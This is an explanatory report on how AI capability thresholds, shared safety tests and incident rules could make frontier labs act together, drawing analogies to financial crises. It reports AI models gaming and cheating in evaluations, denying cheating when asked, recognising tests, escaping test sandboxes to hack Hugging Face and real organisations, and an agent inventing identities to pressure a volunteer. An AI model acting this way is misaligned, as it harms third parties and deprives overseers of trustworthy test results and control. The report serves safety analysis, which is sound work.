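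| Cloud suspension | Customer's conduct | Breach of contract or security risk | Cloud provider | Possibly at once | Provider decides | Provider restores service |

### How many are shared, and how many fire by themselves?

Five of these triggers apply the same measure, level and required response to several developers: the two compute thresholds, the EU and California incident rules, and, from January, New York's incident rule. The June order adds a sixth for companies that volunteer, provided officials apply the same classified test to all of them. The companies' own capability thresholds cover similar dangers but are not shared in this sense.

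The shared triggers mostly require developers to report, assess or disclose. A dozen developers can notify the Commission in the same week without making any model more dangerous, unlike banks that push down a bond's price by all selling it at once. Many simultaneous reports could still overwhelm the officials who read them, and the government's 30-day review could delay several releases at once.

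Only the two compute thresholds take effect without someone first judging what a model can do or what an incident means. Incident deadlines are fixed, but someone has to decide that an event qualifies. OpenAI's alarm is automatic, but the pause depends on staff. No trigger in the table both applies to several developers and automatically stops training or release, the way a circuit breaker stops trading. Executives and officials could still decide to stop training or release at the same time if they trusted the same test results or reacted to the same incident.

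## Could capability thresholds make labs speed up or lower their guard together?

No shared rule automatically stops AI development, so thresholds can amplify risk only through how labs (the companies building frontier models) respond to them. Labs might rush to act before a threshold applies to them, weaken their safeguards because a rival has done so, or all resume work at once when a pause ends. Each has a counterpart in finance, but so far all three are supported more by argument than by evidence.

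### Acting before the threshold applies

If a rule requires expensive safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, a lab nearing that threshold could release its model before the rule takes effect, keep the model just below it, test the model less thoroughly, or report less of what it finds. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* argues, without presenting data, that labs may race to cross a milestone before stricter requirements arrive, or may conceal their progress.

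A lab faces a calculation like that of an investor in a money market fund, who is better off leaving early when p × L > c. The investor's c was close to zero, but a lab's is higher because rushing out a model risks its reputation and may leave it with a worse product to sell.

Labs also mostly lack the feedback that drove the run on those funds, in which each withdrawal gave the remaining investors more reason to leave. Releasing a model early does not bring a rival's model closer to its own threshold. It may take the rival's customers and make the rival hurry, but that pressure exists without thresholds. In the same paper, Mehta proposes a rule tied to the whole industry's progress, which would create feedback more like that in the run because one lab's advance could tighten the requirements for all.

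A legal deadline gives every lab the same date to beat. Under Article 111 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Later models had to comply from the start, so a lab with a model almost ready had a reason to launch it in July. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cutoff, so the extra two years can't have mattered much to it. This is weak evidence about deadlines in general, because the European Commission could not fine developers under these rules until a year later.

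Developers can easily stay under computing thresholds because they can plan for them. This mostly tempts smaller developers. The leading labs' best models have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for years, and those labs would have to stop building frontier models to stay under it.

Capability thresholds leave more room for interpretation, and Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of how it changed its own. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also found and disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Such a test can place a model below a threshold it has crossed, though Anthropic (2026) judged the risk of a serious underestimate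 to be low.

Anthropic made two later changes just as its models were approaching a threshold. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its stronger security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, saying the dangers in question did not require it. Later that month, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic specified that its automated-research threshold would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up research while overall progress stayed steady. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

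Outsiders can't tell from these changes alone whether a company is avoiding a threshold or honestly revising it, because a company discovers which parts of a threshold are badly defined when a model gets close to it.

A lab may also become more cautious as it nears a threshold. By February 2026 Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on subjective assessments alone.

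OpenAI slowed Astra's release before it was sure that the model had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the crossing only on 1 September. By then, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The slowdown may be the first public case of a leading lab holding back a model specifically over its cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

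What OpenAI did is evidence against the idea that thresholds mainly make labs rush or hide. But labs tend to announce when they slow down and not when they test too little, so the public record probably makes the problem look smaller than it is.

### Loosening because a rival has loosened

If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote of its April 2025 framework, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

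1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

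An earlier Anthropic policy had a similar option. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha welcomes the openness of such conditional rules but objects that this one relaxes commitments without reducing any risk. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to wait until its precautions match its rivals', but a single careless competitor with a highly capable model cancels that promise. Anthropic has also promised to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do, which limits how far it could lower its precautions to match theirs.

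One lab's defection could lead others to defect. Suppose labs A, B and C each have a clause like OpenAI's, and a determined attacker tries to misuse all three labs' models. With strong safeguards, the attacker has a 5% chance of success at each lab. Then lab C releases a model with weak safeguards, which raises the chance there to 30%. Lab B relaxes its safeguards, raising its chance to 25%, which is still safer than C. Lab A had treated C's release as an exception, but after B's change it concludes that the risks have changed and relaxes its own safeguards, raising its chance to 20%.

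If the attacker's chances at the three labs are a, b and c, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

The last column of the table is based on the opposite assumption, that any attack able to beat a stricter lab would also beat the weakest one.

| Step | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Overall risk, independent attempts | Overall risk, only the weakest lab matters |
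|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labs strict | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| C defects | 5% | 5% | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| B follows | 5% | 25% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| A follows | 20% | 25% | 30% | 58% | 30% |

If the labs' attempts are independent, the two labs that follow add almost as much risk as the original defector. Each can say that its own step adds less risk than the one before, because it measures the increase from a world its rivals have already made more dangerous. Bank supervisors made a similar mistake when they checked the safety of each bank but not of the whole system.

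In the last column, labs B and A add no risk, which is the best defence of the clause. Someone who can already get help with a weapon from lab C gains little when lab B relaxes its rules. Anthropic adds that careful labs may lose their ability to do safety research if they fall behind.

This defence works better for misuse than for loss of control. Lab B's strict safeguards can't stop people from misusing lab C's model. But if a model might itself act dangerously, each badly controlled model is a separate hazard, so lab C's carelessness doesn't justify lab B relaxing its own controls.

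OpenAI's fourth condition should stop labs from repeatedly loosening their safeguards in response to one another. If every lab must stay safer than the rival it is responding to, none can become less safe than the original defector, and another round of loosening would require a new defector. But this works only if labs can judge one another's safeguards. If each underestimates the others, a lab could let its safeguards become weaker than its rivals' while sincerely believing they were still stronger, which would allow the rivals to loosen again. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not know enough about competitors to tell whether its own rival-based commitments apply.

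The third condition could stop the chain earlier if labs compared the overall risk with its level before the first defection. Public acknowledgement would give officials and customers a chance to object, but the next lab would also learn that it might be free to follow. A legal minimum would be firmer, but California's SB 53 may not supply one, because it mostly holds companies to frameworks they write themselves, and those frameworks can allow them to loosen their safeguards.

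The closest real case is a weakened promise rather than a documented cut in safeguards. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026, and Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic loosened its promise in anticipation of what rivals might do, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one lab pauses for safety while less careful ones press on, had not arisen.

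GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it preferred that companies be honest about their constraints rather than make promises they would not keep. Labs that watch one another can also copy restraint. The most prominent moves since the change have been towards caution, with OpenAI's slowdown in August and Anthropic's delay in November.

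Experiments cited by Mengesha suggest that cooperation can fail even among people who would prefer to cooperate. In these games, modelled on climate change, players must jointly pay enough to avoid a disaster, and their contributions collapse when they are unsure where the danger point lies. AI labs also disagree about where the danger lies, but they know far more about one another than strangers in an experiment do, so the parallel is suggestive at most.

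### Resuming at the same moment

A pause that stops only large training runs may lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. During the pause, chipmakers keep delivering chips and researchers keep finding better methods, and the first large run afterwards can use all of them.

Anthropic's example of normal progress, a ninefold gain each year from more computing power and better algorithms, gives a rough estimate of the gain that builds up during a pause. If nothing slows, a pause of t years stores a gain of 9^t, or about 1.1 times for two weeks, 1.3 times for six weeks and 3 times for six months. Without a six-month pause, a lab that trained a new model every three months would have reached the same point in two steps of about 1.7 times each, and could have found problems after the first.

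The jump would be more dangerous if many labs made it together. Software maintainers might have to repair flaws found by several powerful new models in the same week, while outside testers and government reviewers had a queue of models to check. Each lab would also have a reason to cut corners to be first. Stock markets had similar trouble in October 1987, when a backlog of sales built up over a weekend, and in October 1997, when trading reopened after a halt.

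But the calculation assumes that a pause on large runs slows nothing else. Progress in algorithms would probably slow too, because researchers learn a great deal from large runs. If computing power alone kept growing, tripling each year, a six-month pause would build up a 1.7-fold gain instead of a threefold one, and the rest would be a true delay.

Safety work can also accumulate during a pause. OpenAI used its pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. A large increase in capability with good safeguards may be safer than two small ones without them.

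The size of the jump also depends on how a pause ends. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible and their governments to seek a deal with China. If the talks failed, labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, so even a failed pause would end gradually.

OpenAI's restart in 2026 was gradual. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume, and prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to more secure systems. Smaller training runs resumed after two weeks, but the largest did not restart until 28 August. Some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI also planned to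 open Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before giving more defenders access. But this was one lab choosing when to restart, so its caution is weak evidence of how rivals would behave if a pause ended for all of them on the same day.

Anthropic's latest delay moves the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The small effect could mean that a lab can catch up after a pause or, more simply, that rivals carry on in the meantime. The estimate is based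 on one lab delaying alone, so it doesn't show what a joint pause would do.

A plan that OpenAI published on 30 November could make labs more likely to restart at the same time. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going further. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or how to pass the check. Every lab could resume on the same day if a reviewer cleared the whole industry at once, but labs would probably resume at different times if each had to pass with its own model.

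OpenAI also suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model has reached a threshold, and has published how its own scores have changed. If all labs used and published perplexity scores this way, each could see how close its rivals were to the threshold. Investors in money market funds could similarly see how close funds were to their thresholds in March 2020.

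### What carries one lab's action to another

The three loops depend on different links between labs, and each has at least one weak point.

| | Acting early | Loosening together | Resuming together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial counterpart | Leaving a fund before it reaches the 30% line | Forced sales under shared risk limits | Reopening after a trading halt |
| Do many labs read the same signal? | Yes for legal dates and compute lines, mostly no for company thresholds | Yes, a rival's release or announcement | Only if they share an end date or a test |
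| Do they respond alike? | Unclear, and some have slowed down | Only if they have similar clauses and choose to use them | Probably, since all want to resume |
| Do they respond at the same time? | Perhaps near a legal deadline | Over weeks or months | Yes, if the pause ends for all at once |
| Does the joint response add to the danger? | Yes, if labs test or report less | Yes, unless only the weakest lab matters | Plausibly, by overloading defenders and reviewers |
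| Evidence so far | Ambiguous changes to thresholds, and two labs that became more cautious | One weakened promise, then moves towards caution | One gradual restart by a single lab |

AI has no market price through which one lab's action affects the others, and Mehta points out that nothing continuously reprices a lab's risk. Labs learn quickly of a rival's release, but the news only gives them a reason or an excuse to act. A bank that breaches its limit has to sell assets, but a lab may not respond when a rival loosens its safeguards.

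There are also very few leading labs. One careless lab may be a sixth of the frontier, and the others will notice, whereas one careless bank hardly matters in a large market. But a handful of chief executives can talk to one another far more easily than thousands of investors can. The small number of labs also makes the loops hard to study, because researchers won't have a sample as large as the 34 funds that Federal Reserve economists compared.

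Most decisions about thresholds are discretionary, which should make a chain reaction easier to interrupt. But discretion alone did not protect the money market funds, whose investors withdrew their money even though no board imposed a fee or a gate. A lab that sets its own capability thresholds plays the roles of both board and investor. It has little reason to rush to get ahead of a rule that it can reinterpret or rewrite, so it is more likely to weaken its thresholds when they begin to constrain it than to speed up because of them.

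## What happens when every lab relies on the same tests?

A lab that sets its own capability thresholds usually also chooses the tests that show whether a model has crossed them. If all labs used the same evaluation suite, a single fault in it could mislead them all. That could be better or worse than each lab making its own mistakes, depending on which kind of failure does the most harm.

### Five labs and one test

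Suppose that five labs each have a dangerous model, and that a test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If each lab uses its own test and the tests err independently, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%,

and the chance that all five tests miss is

0.1^5 = 0.001%.

If the labs share one test that gives them all the same answer, it either catches all five models or misses all five.

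| Outcome | Five independent tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests catch all five models | 59% | 90% |
| Tests miss some but not all | 41% | 0% |
| Tests miss all five | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number of misses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sharing a test leaves the average number of misses unchanged but makes them happen together. If a single miss is enough for a catastrophe, the shared test is much better, because the chance of at least one miss is 10%, compared with 41% with separate tests. This applies to models that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, since the terrorist needs only one poorly guarded model, even if the other four are well guarded.

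If the worst danger is that every lab fails at once, the shared test is 10,000 times worse. Failing together would be the worst danger if the labs that catch a problem can protect everyone else. For example, defenders might need at least one trustworthy model to repair the software flaws that a dangerous model exploits.

Independent tests can also give a warning that a shared test can't, because the labs' results differ when some tests catch a danger and others miss it. If the labs' models are similar, a lab whose test missed the danger then has a reason to look again. But the warning is useful only if labs disclose their results and take a rival's alarm seriously.

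Real tests fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a modest amount of shared error can make a joint failure much more likely. Suppose a shared flaw causes all five tests to miss a dangerous model 5% of the time, their other errors are independent, and each test still misses 10% overall. The chance of at least one miss falls to about 28%, but the chance that all five miss is about 5%, roughly 5,000 times the chance with fully independent tests.

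The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If all five models are safe and a test wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, independent tests stop at least one lab 41% of the time but almost never stop all five. A shared test stops all five 10% of the time. The labs might then resume together once someone found the mistake.

### Where common error comes from

Labs that use the same tasks share the tasks' gaps and upper limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to attack. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. Once a model completes a range, the range can't show how much more the model could do. Every lab with a model at that level then loses the use of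 the same test at about the same time.

Graders are another source of shared error. Testers often use an AI model to mark answers because people can't read thousands of long transcripts. Two labs with different tasks but the same grader will share the grader's mistakes. Switching to another company's model may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

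Test answers also leak online, where a model may learn them in training or look them up during the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every attempt. With no special warning, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, including searching the internet for published solutions and reading answer files from the test's own systems. Without the cheated passes, the average fell to 26.1%, and one model's score had been up to five times too high.

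Earlier audits had found much less cheating. The American standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Part of the gap may come from differences in models and definitions, and NIST counted all attempts, not just successful ones. Even so, a lab that relied on the raw scores would have greatly overestimated some models.

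Kouremetis found that the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tests by cheating, and for four, an instruction increased cheating in some cases. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, so a fix for leaked answers may expose a different weakness.

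Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This doesn't prove that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, but a model that did could hide the same danger from every lab using that test. Widely used tests are probably easier to recognise, because descriptions of them end up in the text that models learn from.

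These faults bias results in different directions. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, so in a test for dangerous abilities they mostly cause false alarms. A model that does badly on purpose, or behaves well only while someone is testing it, causes a miss. A test that is too easy can cause either error, depending on where the threshold lies.

### Models that cheat in safety tests

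AISI, a tester that works with several labs, gives direct evidence in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026. AISI asks models to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers, by hacking into a simulated system. The rules limit which systems a model may attack and how. AISI says a model has cheated if it breaks those rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal, whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

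All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a study by Britain's AISI tried to cheat. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 test runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs (about 67), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8% (about 37), according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some.

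A mistake made one test impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Two easy ways of detecting cheating worked poorly. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. If several labs relied on either method, each would probably miss some cheating.

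This is evidence that models have tried to cheat, but not that they have corrupted results. AISI staff read the transcripts behind its published capability tests, and as far as they know, no model has cheated to get a reported score. Even a false score would be some cause for concern, because a model that breaks into the testing system has shown that it can hack something.

The models also cheated in different ways and at different rates, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI concludes that training methods matter a good deal. A shared test with a loophole would therefore mislead some labs more than others, so the 10% chance of total failure in the five-lab example is a worst case. Manual review takes time, and AISI warns that pressure to publish quickly could make thorough checks difficult. If several labs were waiting for one tester, a rushed review could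 affect them all.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

American banks have fought a long dispute over a test they all share. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, tests large banks against an imagined severe recession. Since 2020 the result has helped to set a bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold as a share of risk-weighted assets:

buffer = fall in the capital ratio during the test + four quarters of planned dividends,

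with a minimum of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9%, and it plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%.

The Fed estimates most of the losses with its own models, so an error in one model can affect every bank that holds the relevant asset. In December 2024 bank associations sued the Fed, partly to make it publish the models and scenarios for comment. The Fed had already published a good deal about them, but not everything.

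The Fed governor Michael Barr has led the opposition to full disclosure. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) argues that it would be like handing out the questions before an exam. He fears, among other things, that banks would crowd into assets whose losses the models underestimate. Suppose a model predicts losses of 4% on a type of loan when they would really be 10%. A bank with a tenth of its assets in such loans is short of capital by 0.6% of its assets. If it learns of the error and triples its holding, the shortfall rises to 1.8%, and every other bank has the same reason to buy. Publishing the error would therefore make banks' portfolios more similar, which is what makes forced sales so damaging in a crisis.

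Banks have already exploited what they knew about the Fed's test. In the late 2010s, some bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they offered little real protection, because they would have become too expensive to renew as a recession approached. This is good evidence that banks will game a test, even one they have only partly seen. The claim that full disclosure would make them converge on the same assets is still a prediction.

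Barr also expects public comment to weaken the models over time, because banks have a reason to object when a model overstates their losses but not when it understates them. Public comment would also slow changes to the models. Before 2008, official stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic and missed the growing danger.

The case for disclosure is partly about fairness. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency, unreasonable year-to-year swings and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. The Federal Reserve's proposed rule, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), adds that disclosure could help banks plan their capital better and so supply more credit. SIFMA (2026), a financial industry association writing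 jointly with others, argues that the Fed needs public comment to meet its legal duties. Disclosure could also reduce shared error, since outside researchers can't correct a model they haven't seen.

The banks largely won. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep each bank's buffer at its existing level until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented and described the freeze as the stagnation he had predicted. The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one. In *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, Campbell (2026) reports that the Fed will now seek comment on models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years.

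Bao reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, written for a Chinese financial news site, that the averaging starts in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the total. If a bank's result rises from 3% to 5% and stays there, its buffer will rise by one percentage point a year for two years instead of by two at once. That gives banks more time to adjust but leaves them with less capital in the first year than they need according to the latest test.

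AI labs could exploit a published test more directly than banks can, by training a model on its tasks. Keeping the test secret, as American officials do with their classified cyber tests, limits this but also prevents outsiders from finding its faults. Barr preferred to separate the stress test from capital requirements, so that banks would gain less from gaming it and the Fed could change it freely. He accepted that standard capital rules would then fit each bank's risks less closely. An AI test could similarly inform officials without automatically stopping a release, though it would then be easier to ignore.

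### When everyone relies on one model

Economists and computer scientists have studied what happens when many organisations make decisions with the same model, often calling this "algorithmic monoculture". The term compares the organisations to farms that all plant one crop and can lose everything to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can do harm without such a shock, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

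Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same three applicants. An algorithm usually ranks the applicants correctly, but 10% of the time it puts the best one last. If both firms use it, they both reject that applicant 10% of the time. If each firm instead uses its own interviewer, and each interviewer independently makes the same mistake 15% of the time, both firms reject the best applicant only 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time. So although the algorithm is more accurate than either interviewer, the firms are less likely to both reject the best applicant if they use separate interviewers.

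This result depends on the firms choosing from the same applicants, so that one can hire someone the other overlooked. Labs mostly test their own models, so one lab's good test does not directly correct another's bad one. That is why sharing a test left the average number of misses unchanged in the five-lab example. The hiring result applies more closely when a lab, an outside assessor and a government all examine the same model. If they use the same test, the later reviews may add very little.

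In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) consider what happens when financial firms let AI systems manage their risks. Firms that buy similar systems from a few suppliers and train them on similar data may identify the same risks. In a crisis, a system that predicts the others will withdraw does best to withdraw first, as an investor in a money market fund would. If it predicts they will stay, it can buy at a low price and steady the market.

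AI could therefore calm small shocks and make severe ones worse. It would also act faster, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann base this on economic reasoning, not on data from a crisis that AI caused. Their point about speed may be the most useful one for AI safety tests. Staff who review a shared test's results before acting have some time to notice that the test is wrong. If each lab's software stopped or approved work as soon as a result arrived, the error could take effect at every lab before anyone questioned it.

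### The case for common tests

The strongest practical reason to share a test is that labs can't choose an easy one. Suppose a lab can pick from five independent tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If it runs all five and reports the most favourable result, its chance of clearing a dangerous model rises from 10% to 41%. If five labs do this, each with its own five tests, the chance that at least one clears a dangerous model is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%, compared with 10% for a single compulsory test. The average number of labs that clear a dangerous model rises from 0.5 with the compulsory test to about 2.

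Few labs would be so cynical, but an honest lab can drift in the same direction if its staff find more fault with a test that would delay a release than with one that would allow it. The independent tests in the first calculation keep their advantage only if each lab commits to a test before seeing the results.

Common tests also let outsiders compare models. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. They could not have drawn that conclusion from scores on different tests, because separate measures of the same thing can differ widely, as commonly used models of market risk do.

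A shared test can also cost less, because one team builds it, secures it and checks the transcripts for cheating. If labs spent some of the savings on improving the test, they could lower its miss rate. Cutting the rate from 10% to 5% would halve both the average number of misses and the chance that all five labs fail together, though that 5% chance would still be far higher than with independent tests.

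A common test helped calm the banking crisis in 2009, when investors did not trust American banks' own estimates of their losses. Officials tested 19 large institutions against the same severe recession scenario, published the results and required ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of the ten raised the money privately within six months, and measures of the banks' default risk returned to their levels before the worst of the crisis. By Barr's account, a government promise to support banks that could not raise the money played a big role. Investors could see from the results which banks needed capital, and the promise gave them less reason to pull their money out of those banks.

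AI testers have no comparable backup if a shared test fails or goes offline. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people. AISI had reported the incident in August and could not resume most testing until the end of September. In the meantime, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cyber abilities. Any lab that relied on AISI alone for such tests would have had no outside check during the pause.

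## What happens when one incident sets off every response?

An incident is more likely than a test to set off many responses at once. Labs get test results at different times, as each finishes a model, but news of an accident can reach every lab, customer and government on the same day.

The best example so far is from July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models broke out of the test environment and then into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

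### Alarms that came too early to seem important

The first responses to the incident were too weak. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to AI agents that were using shared software to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents then used the software so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Investigators found that agents had taken control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through another flaw. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

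OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That judgement is made in hindsight, but the sequence of events shows the danger of leaving a trigger to the discretion of people who don't yet understand what is happening.

### Who responded, and why

Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The company closed the entry point, replaced stolen credentials and notified law enforcement. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

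OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a new alarm led its staff to files that the agents had stored outside the company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed on a warning, Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same break-in, replied that it had already replaced two of them.

OpenAI stopped the test, cut the research environment's network access and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026). By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

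Anthropic responded to the news by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. In six of the runs, the earliest in April, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

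Anthropic copied OpenAI in conducting the review, but it based the halt on its own evidence. The difference matters because copying a search is mostly harmless. If every lab checks its records in the same week, no lab's check makes another's less useful, and several may find the same fault.

Anthropic's three incidents all involved Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for several labs and had left a supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet. Meta blamed the same contractor when it confirmed in early August that one of its models had attacked a real company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the model had been looking for a fictional company with the same name. OpenAI and Google later disclosed cases involving Irregular. Irregular has since fixed the fault. The incidents came to light together largely because the labs shared a tester.

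The case of Britain's AISI shows the danger of not reacting to another organisation's accident. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, AISI began a test in which its agents acted against real people between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, which the volunteer refused. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alarm, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

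The companies whose services the agents had used mostly made repairs. JFrog, which makes the software that the OpenAI agents exploited, had issued fixes by 28 July. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such accidents, counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes. Modal, a cloud company, explained that agents had exploited a customer's unprotected program, not its own platform. GitHub, a site for sharing code, helped AISI remove what its agents had left behind.

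Governments moved more slowly. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, senators of both parties sent the company questions. One of them, Josh Hawley, called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

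| Date in 2026 | Response | Did a rule require it? | Did it follow another actor? | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face contains the intrusion and goes public | No rule cited | No | Reduced it, and helped OpenAI find the cause |
| 20–25 July | OpenAI stops the test and shuts down the research model | No, its own decision | Partly, since Hugging Face's findings confirmed the link | Reduced it |
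| 23 July | Anthropic reviews old tests and stops new ones | No | The review did, the halt did not | Reduced it, by finding unnoticed break-ins |
| By 28 July | JFrog repairs its software | No rule cited | It acted on OpenAI's private warning | Reduced it for other users too |
| 28 July | AISI stops its tests | Its own security procedures | No | Reduced it, but interrupted outside testing |
| 5 August | Meta confirms a break-in | No rule cited | It followed a press report | Little direct effect |
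| August–September | Alabama and senators demand answers | No, officials chose to act | Unclear | Too early to tell |
| 18 September | Google confirms three break-ins from May | No rule cited | It followed a press inquiry | Little, because it came so late |

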